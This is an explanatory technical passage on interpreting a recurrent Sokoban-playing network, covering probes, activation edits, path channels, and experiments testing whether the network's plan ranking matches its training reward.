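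6. Look for other heuristics that would produce the same result, and separate them with a further test, as the permeable wall did.
7. Repeat the test on many levels and with several separately trained policies.

In Sokoban, the suspected heuristic might be to put boxes on targets as soon as possible. The tester would then use levels where quickly placing three boxes traps the fourth, but a slower order solves the level. A policy that falls into the trap might do so because it doesn't recognize it. For the fourth step, the tester could therefore add levels with the same trap, where the push that causes it looks like a shortcut but puts no box on a target. If the policy avoids the trap in those levels and falls into it only when the push puts a box on a target, it is probably falling into the trap because of the targets.

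Even this result would leave two explanations. The number of boxes on targets might be part of the policy's objective and count for more than solving the level. Or the objective might favour the solution, and the number of boxes on targets might be only a heuristic that makes the search try pushes onto targets first and settle on one before it finds anything better. Telling these explanations apart requires finding where the network represents its plans and changing what it uses to choose between them, as Taufeeque and colleagues did to find out why their Sokoban network tends to take the shorter path.

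## Finding the plan inside a network

A network that plays Sokoban well may be following a plan, or it may only have learned a good reaction to each position. We can ask whether a heuristic or an objective selected a bad plan only if the network has a plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, propose that a network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model must be able to predict the network's future actions from its present activations. Second, changing the activations so that the simple model predicts different actions must make the network take those actions.

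### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) in *An investigation of model-free planning* to test whether a network without built-in planning machinery could learn to plan from reward alone. The DRC's code does not simulate moves or store a tree of positions. They looked for evidence of planning in the network's behaviour. For example, when a DRC trained on levels with four boxes was given levels with seven, its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent. A planner would do this, but a complicated set of learned heuristics might too, as Bush and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

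The version that researchers have examined most closely, DRC(3,3), chooses each move as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the level into 32 numbers for each square. It consists of convolutions, which compute each square's numbers from a small patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result in turn. A ConvLSTM layer is a convolutional layer with a memory. For every square, it stores a hidden state and a cell state of 32 numbers each, and it computes gates that control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds.
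3. The same three layers run twice more with the same weights. Each run is called a tick. At each new tick, the first layer also receives the third layer's output from the tick before.
4. After the third tick, a final block combines the third layer's hidden state from all squares and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates the future reward.

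The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a plan it began earlier. The policy and value outputs have separate final weights, and only the policy determines the move. The value estimate serves as a baseline during training.

The network has 1,285,125 parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final block. *An investigation of model-free planning* lists 2,042,376 for DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed with its authors that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

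Convolutions preserve the layout of the board, so each square of the level has its own 192 numbers, 64 in each of the three layers. This makes the DRC easier to examine than most networks, because researchers know roughly where to look for information about what will happen on a given square.

### Reading the plan with a probe

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both looked for two facts about each square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction of the agent's next move there. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct values by recording the network as it played each level, so the values describe the network's own future behaviour, including its mistakes.

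A linear probe has one list of weights w_k for each of the five values. It multiplies these weights by the activations g at a square and adds up the products, which gives a score, or logit, for each value:

l_k = w_k · g.

The probe predicts the value with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Bush and colleagues gave each probe the 32 numbers of one layer's cell state, so it had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, and it applied the same weights to every square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

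Such a small probe can't work out the solution to a level, but it could use clues visible on the board, such as a box next to a target. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the board itself, and these did far worse. Giving the probes a 3 × 3 patch of squares helped the comparison probes considerably but hardly improved the ones that read the network's activations. The network had apparently already gathered the information about each square's future at that square.

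Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because boxes never cross most squares and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Both teams used F1 instead. It combines precision P, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes all 192 numbers for a square and tested them on the hardest set of levels, leaving out the first five moves of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4 percent and the agent-direction probe 72.3 percent. The box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

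When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Most of the errors were in the agent's own path, especially where it walked without pushing a box.

A probe's F1 measures how well a network's moves can be predicted from its activations, not how good those moves are. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a box-direction probe on a ResNet, a network without a memory, and the probe reached an F1 of 84.5 percent. But the ResNet solved 59.4 percent of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6 percent for the DRC. Probes can therefore decode bad plans as well as good ones, which makes them useful for diagnosis.

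### Changing the plan by editing activations

To test the second condition, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

This raises the logit for value k, so the probe is more likely to predict k there. If the network uses the same information, its behaviour should change too.

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Without an edit, the network took the short route. The edit added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

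| Edited path | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the network less likely to take it. Their success rate also varied widely between random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The clearest evidence that the network uses its plan for the boxes therefore comes from the third layer, where the trained vectors worked in 80.6 percent of cases and the random ones in 4.1 percent.

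These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on ordinary difficult levels, where they needed a more precise method. Adding a fixed vector always raises the logit by the same amount, which may be too little in one position and too much in another. They instead chose a target α for the logit and looked for the smallest change to the activations h that reaches it. With p as the probe's weights for the desired direction, the solution is

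h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

For example, let p = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and α = 30. The logit h·p is 7, so it must rise by 23. Since ‖p‖² is 25, the edit adds 23/25 of p, which gives h′ = (3.76, 4.68) and a logit of 30. If the logit is already above α, the edit does nothing. They also set the logits of the other four values to zero.

If α is too low, the network behaves as before, and if it is too high, the agent starts to move at random. The table below gives results for the best α found for each probe. Two of the probes predicted which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next.

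| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts every attempted edit. For the box-direction probe's best case, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. They introduced this measure because the network seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck, for example by pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave. A network that checks its moves in some way should resist such edits, so we shouldn't expect a perfect average score.

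The best-case measure is generous, however, because three independent attempts with a 49.3 percent chance each would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. The gap between the two columns is therefore weak evidence that deadlocks explain the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the interventions may also have failed because they edited only the activations at the current square of the box, target or agent. The activations at other squares still described the old plan, and the contradiction may have disrupted the network. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

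Edits meant to change the agent's path worked more than 90 percent of the time for Bush and colleagues but only 7.1 percent of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. The difference may come from the test conditions. Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent first had to walk to the boxes, and they edited several squares at every step. On ordinary levels, much of the agent's path follows from where the boxes have to go. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from their own simple levels that the network follows its plan for the boxes when it has one and relies on the agent's directions otherwise. An edit's success can therefore depend on the situation, so a low average doesn't prove that the network never uses the information.

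### From probes to path channels

A probe combines many activations into one prediction, which makes it hard to know which of them matter. In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found they didn't need probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers' hidden states by hand.

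| What the channel marks | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, on all squares | 4 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

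The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The plan for moving boxes right, for example, can be read from where a box-right channel is active. Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and a few channels use negative values instead of positive ones, so the researchers had to correct for both.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first move while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second move also appears in a short-term channel.

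The plan reaches the policy in stages. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, and one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel shifted one square up. Other channels then select the direction at the agent's current square. The network spreads this signal over the whole board, and the network's final block turns it into a move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. In the first test, they set a group of channels' previous values to zero before each move and recomputed them from the current observation, so the channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. On medium-difficulty levels, resetting the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference could come from resetting more channels, so they also tried random sets of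 37 path channels. This reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent, about four times the effect of the 37 non-path channels.

In the second test, they edited channels according to their labels at 10,000 points in play and checked whether the network changed its action as intended.

| What they edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, all squares | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
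| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024, best case) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024, best case) | 20.7% |

The box-movement channels are better evidence for a plan than the next-action channels, because they mark moves many steps ahead. The next-action channels have the highest scores but hold only the coming move. The box-movement channels' advantage over the box-direction probe is small, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement for the agent's path, from 20.7 to 53.2 percent, is much clearer. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they did not exclude the other cases.

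They also examined four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points. In these, a program labelled each channel that predicted a kind of movement almost perfectly. On the original network, this program found the manually labelled box and agent channels with an F1 of only 73.7 percent, so its counts are approximate. In each new network, it found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All four had short-term and long-term channels, and their averaged weights showed the same pattern for extending plans as the original network's. The replication supports the description of the channels and weights, but the results of the two tests above come from the original network alone.

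### How the network builds a plan

Because single channels have a clear meaning, the weights between them do too. Taufeeque and colleagues used these weights to work out how the network constructs a path. Bush and colleagues had already seen in their probes' predictions that paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, but they hadn't identified the weights responsible.

**Starting a path.** The encoder is linear, so its weights and the weights from it to a gate combine into a single 9 × 9 kernel, a grid of weights that the network applies around every square. These kernels respond to the colours that mark the agent, boxes and targets. In a box-right channel, they produce activation at a few squares to the right of a box, where a path might begin, and a few to the left of a target, where it might end.

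Other kernels extend the plan by connecting the hidden state to its next version. In a box-right channel, a forward kernel passes activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, and a backward kernel passes it to the left. Turn kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a path going down can continue to the right. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue in the same direction.

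Suppose a box is on square 2 of an open row and its target is on square 7. The plan is to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In an idealized version of the process, the box-right channel starts with activation on squares 2 and 6. After one extension it is also active on 3 and 5, and after a second it is active on 4, which completes the path. Extending only forwards from square 2 would take four extensions. The difference matters because activation moves only one square per convolution.

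On its own, the forward kernel would also activate square 7 and continue past the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values there, which cancel the activation. Negative values at walls and other obstacles also keep the path from running through them and help the network abandon paths that lead nowhere.

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, which gives the state that each action leads to. When the agent pushes a box right, the box moves one square, and the kernel for that direction shifts activation one square to the right. The negative values at obstacles reflect that some pushes are impossible. The network learned these rules without being trained to predict the next position. The kernels encode only changes in the position of one box or the agent, whereas a full transition model would return the whole board after each push, including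 how the new position of one box restricts the others.

If this explanation is right, changing the kernels should change how far a plan can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. The network's final block accepts only the original size, so they replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, and its path channels faded as the path got longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic. The experiment supports the explanation well because the researchers derived the change from the mechanism and did not retrain the network.

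The explanation is still incomplete. The clean pattern appears when the kernels are averaged. Many of the individual box-down kernels the researchers show have it, but most don't, and the researchers describe most of the exceptions as shifted versions or ones with an extra square or two. They can't yet explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. A fault in either process could produce a bad plan even if every path channel works as described.

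### Why decoding a quantity doesn't explain its role

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the earlier probes' lower scores to the probes giving weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, as well as to channels that held it. For example, suppose a network moves right if channel u is above 0.8 and ignores channel v, but in the training data both are always 1 or both 0. A probe can predict the move perfectly on this data by adding u and v and predicting "right" if the sum is above 1. If both are 0, the smallest edit that raises the sum to 1.2 adds 0.6 to each. The probe now predicts "right", but the network doesn't move right because u is still below 0.8. Adding the full 1.2 to u would have worked.

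A successful probe may therefore read a quantity that the network doesn't use, and an edit may fail even though the network uses the quantity it targets. The next-box probe illustrates the first risk. A rule for which box to work on first would be a search heuristic, and the probe predicted the next box with an F1 of 74.2 percent, better than the agent-direction probe did for the agent's moves. But this accuracy doesn't show that the probe located such a heuristic, because editing the activations along the probe's direction worked in only 5.5 percent of cases on average. The network may choose the next box elsewhere, or the choice may follow from its plans for all the boxes.

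Reading a quantity from a network with a probe does not show that the quantity is part of the network's objective. The number of boxes on targets, for example, is visible on the board, so a probe could learn to read it whether the network uses it as part of its objective, as a search heuristic or not at all. To show that the number is part of the objective, a researcher would have to change the network's internal representation of it while two complete plans are available, and check whether the network then chooses the other plan. If the change only affects which paths the network extends first, the number is acting as a heuristic.

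## Finding what ranks the plans inside a network, and comparing it with the reward

When a box can reach its target by two routes, some quantity inside the network has to determine which route the agent uses. Researchers who find this quantity can compare it with the reward and investigate whether the network ranks the routes wrongly, or would rank them correctly but settles on one before finding the other. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish these two cases. Finding the quantity in the DRC took two attempts.

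### A probe for plan values that found nothing

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if the network compared plans by value, the activations along each candidate path might contain that path's value. They trained linear probes to predict the network's value output and measured R², the share of the output's variation that a probe accounts for.

| Activations the probe reads | R², depending on the layer |
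|---|---|
| The whole board | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average over all squares | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

Only a probe that reads one square at a time could show different values on different paths. The researchers looked at this probe's predictions on the board, found no such pattern, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the same work, still calls the network a mesa-optimizer and notes that it performs better with more time to think. That improvement is evidence of some kind of search, but it doesn't show what standard the search uses.

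The averaged probe probably succeeded because most of the remaining reward consists of fixed bonuses minus 0.1 per step, so the number of steps left nearly determines the value. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. The network therefore contains information about plan length, but this doesn't show that it uses that information to choose a plan.

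A probe also finds only what it was trained to predict, which here was one number for the whole position. If the network chooses between routes by some other quantity, there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on the value output to detect it.

### Path strength as a kind of value

In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reached a different view by reading the network's weights. They argue that the strength of a path channel's activation matters as well as the direction the channel marks, because the network uses that strength to drop some routes and choose among the rest.

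They compare these strengths to a value function, most closely a Q function, which gives the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. A path channel likewise holds one number for each square and push direction. But a Q function describes the whole board, whereas the path channels treat each box separately, and each of the three layers has its own version. Another difference is that a planning program computes a plan's value and stores it, while in the DRC the strengths along a path keep influencing one another until they settle.

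Path strength helps determine which plan the network chooses, because one mechanism weakens routes that run into obstacles and another makes different directions compete at the same square.

### How negative activation prunes a path

The kernels that extend a path pass both positive and negative activation from each square to its neighbours. A bad outcome at one end of a path can therefore weaken the path at the other end, where the network has to choose a direction. This is similar to how a game-playing program carries a bad result back up its search tree.

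Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 × 20 level with a dead end. While building a route backwards from the target, the network came to a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so it extended the straight branch. That branch reached a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. There, one of the layer's gates became strongly negative, which made the path channel negative too. The negative activation then spread back along the branch until the other direction at the junction could become active. This new branch met the path growing from the box and completed the solution. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues show the dead end at step 5 and the corrected path at step 9.

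The explanation was checked by replacing the negative activations near the wall with their absolute values. The network then kept the bad branch and tried to connect the route through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels. In each case, the activation of a planned square had dropped by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative. The edit stopped the planned square from losing activation in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9 percent of cases in the short-term channels. They explain that negative activation in the short-term channels also comes from competition between directions and from heuristics that avoid deadlocks, and they expect that filtering out those cases would raise the lower figure.

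The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because taking the absolute value both removes a negative influence and adds a positive one. Suppose a planned square has strength 0.8, and its next strength is 0.6 times its own plus 0.6 times its neighbour's. A neighbour at −0.6 reduces it to 0.12. Changing the neighbour to +0.6 raises the result to 0.84, so the edit succeeds. But setting the neighbour to zero would give 0.48, so the square would have lost 40 percent of its strength even without the negative activation. Setting the neighbour to zero is therefore the better test of whether the negative activation caused the drop.

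The selection of cases also limits what we can learn from the experiment about bad plans. Every case began with an already weakened path, and the success rate doesn't depend on whether that path was good. An engineer looking for a pruning fault would want to know how often the network weakens the best path. Weakening it has an effect like that of an unsafe pruning rule in a chess program, at least until the network rebuilds the path.

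Pruning alone can solve some problems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that spreads negative marks from the dead ends of a maze. Where several corridors meet, the network passes on a negative mark if every mark that has arrived is negative, and a positive mark if at least one is positive. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one route between any two points, and removing the dead ends leaves that route. In Sokoban, a box often has several open routes to its target, and pruning leaves them all in place, so the network needs some way to choose between them.

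### How competing directions suppress one another

Among the short-term channels, the weights between different directions are mostly negative, so at each square a strong "down" activation reduces the "right" activation, and vice versa. Each direction's activation also reinforces itself, so a small lead over the others grows.

For example, suppose "down" starts at a strength of 0.55 and "right" at 0.45. At each update, a direction's new strength is 1.4 times its own minus 0.4 times the other's, with a minimum of zero. These numbers are invented, but Taufeeque and colleagues found this pattern in the weights.

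| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, both directions would stay active. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in a level where a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared almost immediately. The "down" channels support themselves slightly more strongly, which broke the tie, and the other route disappeared within about three steps. When they set the weights between the two directions' channels to zero, both routes remained.

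This demonstration used only one purpose-built level, but most of the five networks trained from different starting points had the same combination of self-support and mutual suppression in their weights. The long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can keep a later plan for a second box while it chooses the first box's next move.

The competition compares the strengths of the directions at a square without adding up the cost of each route, and it works the same way whatever made one direction stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a specialized heuristic can therefore influence the final plan by adding activation to a path or subtracting it. They suspect that several channels they could not label do this, because these channels seem to matter more on difficult levels.

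This makes the network unusually prone to heuristic-objective confusion. In A*, a bad estimate can change the order in which the search reaches plans, but the program still records each finished plan's cost separately. In the DRC, a heuristic's contribution becomes part of the number used to choose between the routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe no later step that removes it.

### When the network takes the longer path

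The network usually finds the shortest route from a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it was keeping whichever valid route it completed first, rather than choosing a route because it was short. To test this, they built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting hidden state and let it fill in the last few squares.

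| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Which connects first | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Neither | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | The 7-square route | 7 squares |

When two squares were missing from each route, the network extended both to the target and chose the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the longer route arrived with higher activation because the network was extending it in a straight line. When one more square was missing from the longer route, the shorter one connected first and the network chose it. A network that chose the route with fewer squares would have taken the 7-square route both times.

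In the main text, they summarize the result as the network picking the path that connects to the target first. That fits the second row and most ordinary play, but it can't explain the first row, where both paths connect at the same time. A better description is that the network picks the stronger path, and that a path usually becomes stronger by connecting first.

It also explains why the network normally appears to value short paths. In the idealized process from the previous section, a path starts with its first and last squares active and gains one square at each end per extension. A 7-square path has five squares to fill and needs three extensions, while a 13-square path has eleven to fill and needs six. The shorter path connects when the longer one is only about half filled, and then suppresses it before it can connect. The experiment removed this advantage by giving the longer path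 a head start of several squares.

The rule resembles a search that stops as soon as it generates the goal, which finds the shortest plan if shorter plans are always generated first. The DRC's paths grow at a fairly even rate from both ends, so the first to connect is usually the shortest. The rule can select a longer path when that path starts ahead or grows more easily than the others.

Straight paths grow more easily than paths with turns, which is useful up to a point. After pushing a box right, the agent stands to its left. To push it down, the agent must first walk to the square above it, which takes two moves if the way is clear. A route therefore takes one move for each push plus about two for each corner. Training has made turns weaker, so the way paths grow partly accounts for these extra moves.

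### What the reward requires

To judge the experiment, we need to know how the reward ranks the two routes. In a level with one box, the bonuses come to 11. If we ignore corners and the walk to the box, a route with n pushes earns 11 − 0.1n, which is 10.3 for the shorter route and 9.7 for the longer one. The six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6, or about 6 percent.

During training, however, the network was under more pressure than this to finish quickly. Taufeeque and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.97, so a route of n pushes is worth

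11γ^(n−1) − 0.1(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ).

This comes to 8.5 for the shorter route and 6.5 for the longer one. The difference is now about 2.0, or 23 percent of the shorter route's value, mostly from receiving the 11 points later. Comparing only the step penalties would underestimate how strongly training favoured the shorter route.

Corners add moves, so if the shorter route had three more corners than the longer one, both would take the same number of moves, and with four more the longer route would take fewer. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore count the agent's moves as well as the box's.

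The better route only has to end up with the higher path strength. The strengths don't have to equal either set of numbers, so 0.9 and 0.8 would work as well as 10.3 and 9.7. In the first row of the table above, the order is wrong.

### The value output does depend on length

The network's value output behaves differently from path strength. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network computes the value by counting the active squares in the path channels. A longer plan has more active squares, and so a lower estimated value. Counting would also explain why a probe could predict the value so well from the average over all squares.

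If this is right, the network uses information about path length to predict reward but not to choose between paths. An engineer who examined only the value output would wrongly conclude that the penalty for each step affects the network's choices. The CoinRun agent's critic and policy differed in a similar way.

Recording the value output during the longer-path experiment could test this directly. While both routes are active, the count should include both, so the estimate should be too low. Once one route has won, the estimate should be lower if the winner is the longer route than if it is the shorter one. If the network predicts less reward for the longer route but takes it anyway, that would be strong evidence that the two quantities are separate.

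### Three explanations of the result

The first possibility is that the network learned an objective without a step cost, which is how Taufeeque and colleagues interpret it. They write that the value in the path channels does not capture plan length at all, and that the preference for shorter paths lies entirely in the kernels that extend them. The two-plan test from hand-written planners also places the fault in the objective, because the network chooses between the routes by path strength, and the longer route had the higher path strength.

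"Not at all" is a strong claim to base on this experiment. The result shows only that any penalty for length was smaller than the advantage of arriving in a straight line, so a small penalty could still exist. In ordinary play, a path's activation also fades as the path grows, and the network often can't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. This works as a crude penalty on very long paths. Writing most of the path into the hidden state may have masked this effect.

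The network may instead have a sound objective and a biased search. It would then contain a standard that favours the shorter route, but the competition would end before that standard could affect the choice. The value output shows that the network tracks length, and some evidence suggests that it can revise a path after choosing it. In an almost empty level from the 2024 work, the researchers used a probe to force a box along a winding path for four steps. When they stopped, the network switched to a path with fewer turns. But the kernels already favour straight paths, so this change doesn't require a standard based on length. In the mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, nothing feeds the count of active squares back into the competition.

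The result could also be an artefact. The researchers wrote the hidden state by hand, and the network may never produce two nearly complete routes of such different lengths by itself. They used a single level, and the outcome may depend on how strong they made each path.

An unedited level from 2024 makes this less likely. It contained one box beside its target and two equally long ways for the agent to walk there. The agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. By then, going left was six steps longer than continuing, again a difference of 0.6 in reward, so here too the agent gave up the shorter remaining path, without any editing. The chain of predicted directions reached the box only after the third step. When the researchers strengthened one of the paths on the first step alone, the agent followed it without turning back. This evidence is indirect because the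 competing paths were for the agent, not for a box. The network also sometimes walks in circles early in a level to gain computing time, which could account for some of the wasted steps.

On balance, the omitted step cost is the best explanation of the three. It follows from both the weights and the experiment, and it doesn't require an additional, undiscovered mechanism. This conclusion applies only to how one network chooses a route for one box.

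### Why the researchers call the difference benign

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference between path strength and the training reward as benign. The network still solves the level, and it usually takes a short route because short routes connect first. They refer to a learned value function in their paper, but more cautiously to "sort of a value function" in their talk.

The caution is reasonable, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicit objective, and path strength is a borderline case. It ranks routes, and changing it changes which one the network follows. But it also guides how unfinished paths grow, and it combines the effects of obstacles, straight lines, early arrival and unidentified heuristics. One could equally call it a heuristic that also determines the final choice.

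Whether the difference stays harmless depends on the search. If the network prefers short paths only because they connect first, letting more paths finish before it chooses could make its choices worse. A more thorough search made machine translations worse in the same way, by finding the empty translations that beam search had missed. A developer who improved the DRC's search without knowing this might see longer solutions and wrongly blame the improvement.

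### An experiment that would separate the explanations

This suggests an experiment on ordinary levels where a box has a short and a long route. Researchers could temporarily switch off the weights that make directions suppress one another, so that both routes can form naturally. Once both are complete and their strengths have stopped changing, the researchers would switch the weights back on and see which route wins.

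The routes should have the same number of corners and the same kind of final approach. Each level should also appear in mirrored and rotated versions, because the network favours some directions when routes are otherwise equal. A separate set of trials should repeat the original experiment with many levels and several starting strengths.

| Explanation | Competition delayed on unedited levels | Original experiment repeated more widely |
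|---|---|---|
| The objective omits step cost | The shorter route loses most of its advantage | Length has little effect when both routes connect together |
| The objective is sound but the search is biased | The shorter route wins at least as often as before | The shorter route wins if both routes have time to settle |
| The result is an artefact | The shorter route still usually wins | The longer route wins only on a few levels or at certain strengths |

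The most informative measurement is how the shorter route's success rate changes with the delay. Extra time should help if the objective is sound but the search is hasty, and should do harm if haste is the only reason for choosing short routes.

Switching off the weights could disrupt the network in other ways, so the researchers would need a control, such as delaying the competition in levels where one of the two routes is blocked. If the network still takes the open route, the delay hasn't damaged its ability to plan.

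### A general procedure for networks

The same approach can work for other networks that form plans, provided researchers can identify at least two of those plans while the network is choosing.

The first task is to find the quantity that ranks the plans. It must differ between two complete plans, and changing it must change which plan the network follows. The value output is an obvious candidate but, as the DRC shows, it may have no effect on the choice. It often helps to start at a choice between alternatives, such as a square where a box could go in two directions, and trace which weights strengthen one over the other. A probe may find nothing simply because its labels described the wrong quantity.

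The next step is to derive from the reward how the quantity should rank pairs of plans. Only the sign of the difference has to be right. The calculation should include discounting and anything that indirectly lowers the return, such as the agent's walk around a corner. Any term that adds the same amount to both plans cancels out, as with potential-based rewards.

The next step is to build cases where the quantity and the reward disagree. These are much easier to find by reading the mechanism than by guessing from behaviour. Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew that paths grow square by square and that the strongest one wins, they could see that a long path with a head start should beat a short one. Matching cases where the two agree are also needed to check that the network still works normally.

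The last step is to run two interventions. The first changes the ranking quantity while keeping both plans available, which tests whether that quantity decides between them. The second tests the search by making both plans fully available without changing their ranking. If the network now chooses the better plan, its search had not made that plan available in time; if it still chooses the worse one, the error is in its ranking. Repeating both tests on states that the network reaches by itself, and on separately trained networks, guards against artefacts.

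The procedure could help with the Sokoban policy described earlier, which places three boxes quickly and traps the fourth. Trapping the fourth box reduces the score from 14 points to 3 before step costs, a much larger difference than that between a long and a short route. A researcher could find a level where one box's route determines whether the fourth gets trapped, then let the network form both the trapping route and a safe one before they compete. If the network then chooses the safe route, the policy had been settling on the trapping route before the safe one was ready. If it still chooses the trapping route, path strength fails to reflect the loss of the fourth box.

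We have some reason to expect the second result, because the path channels process each box separately. In one level from the 2024 work, the agent kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target, and each box's path may have looked fine on its own. The test would be harder to run if the trap depended on which box the agent moves first, because researchers don't yet know how the network chooses the first box, and so don't know what to change.

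## Ruling out other causes of a bad plan

A network can choose a bad plan even if its objective is right and its heuristic is sound. It may have run out of time, walked in circles while its plan was still forming, lost the most distant steps of a long plan, or relied on a wrong model of what an action does. The task may also have no solution. These causes are easier to test for than a wrong ranking of plans inside the network, so it makes sense to rule them out first. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, but if nobody has solved the level, the check for an impossible task should come first.

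### Too little computation

Researchers give the DRC network more time by showing it the first observation repeatedly and ignoring the moves it proposes. Its memory keeps updating while the board stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. This is a net gain, since the network solved 6.87 percent of the levels only with the thinking steps and 2.23 percent only without them.

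In one level that needed extra thinking steps, the network without them first pushed a box one square to the right. It then tried to bring a second box to its target and blocked the way for a third. With six thinking steps, it moved the second box first and left room for the third. On average across such levels, the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. *Pacing outside the box* reports that with thinking steps, the network placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner.

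The most likely explanation for the hasty behaviour is an unfinished search, in which the better plan was missing or incomplete when the network started to move. A policy that values boxes on targets more than solving the level could behave the same way. The results on these levels are evidence against that explanation, because the network stopped putting the box on a target early when it was given extra thinking steps, with no change to its weights.

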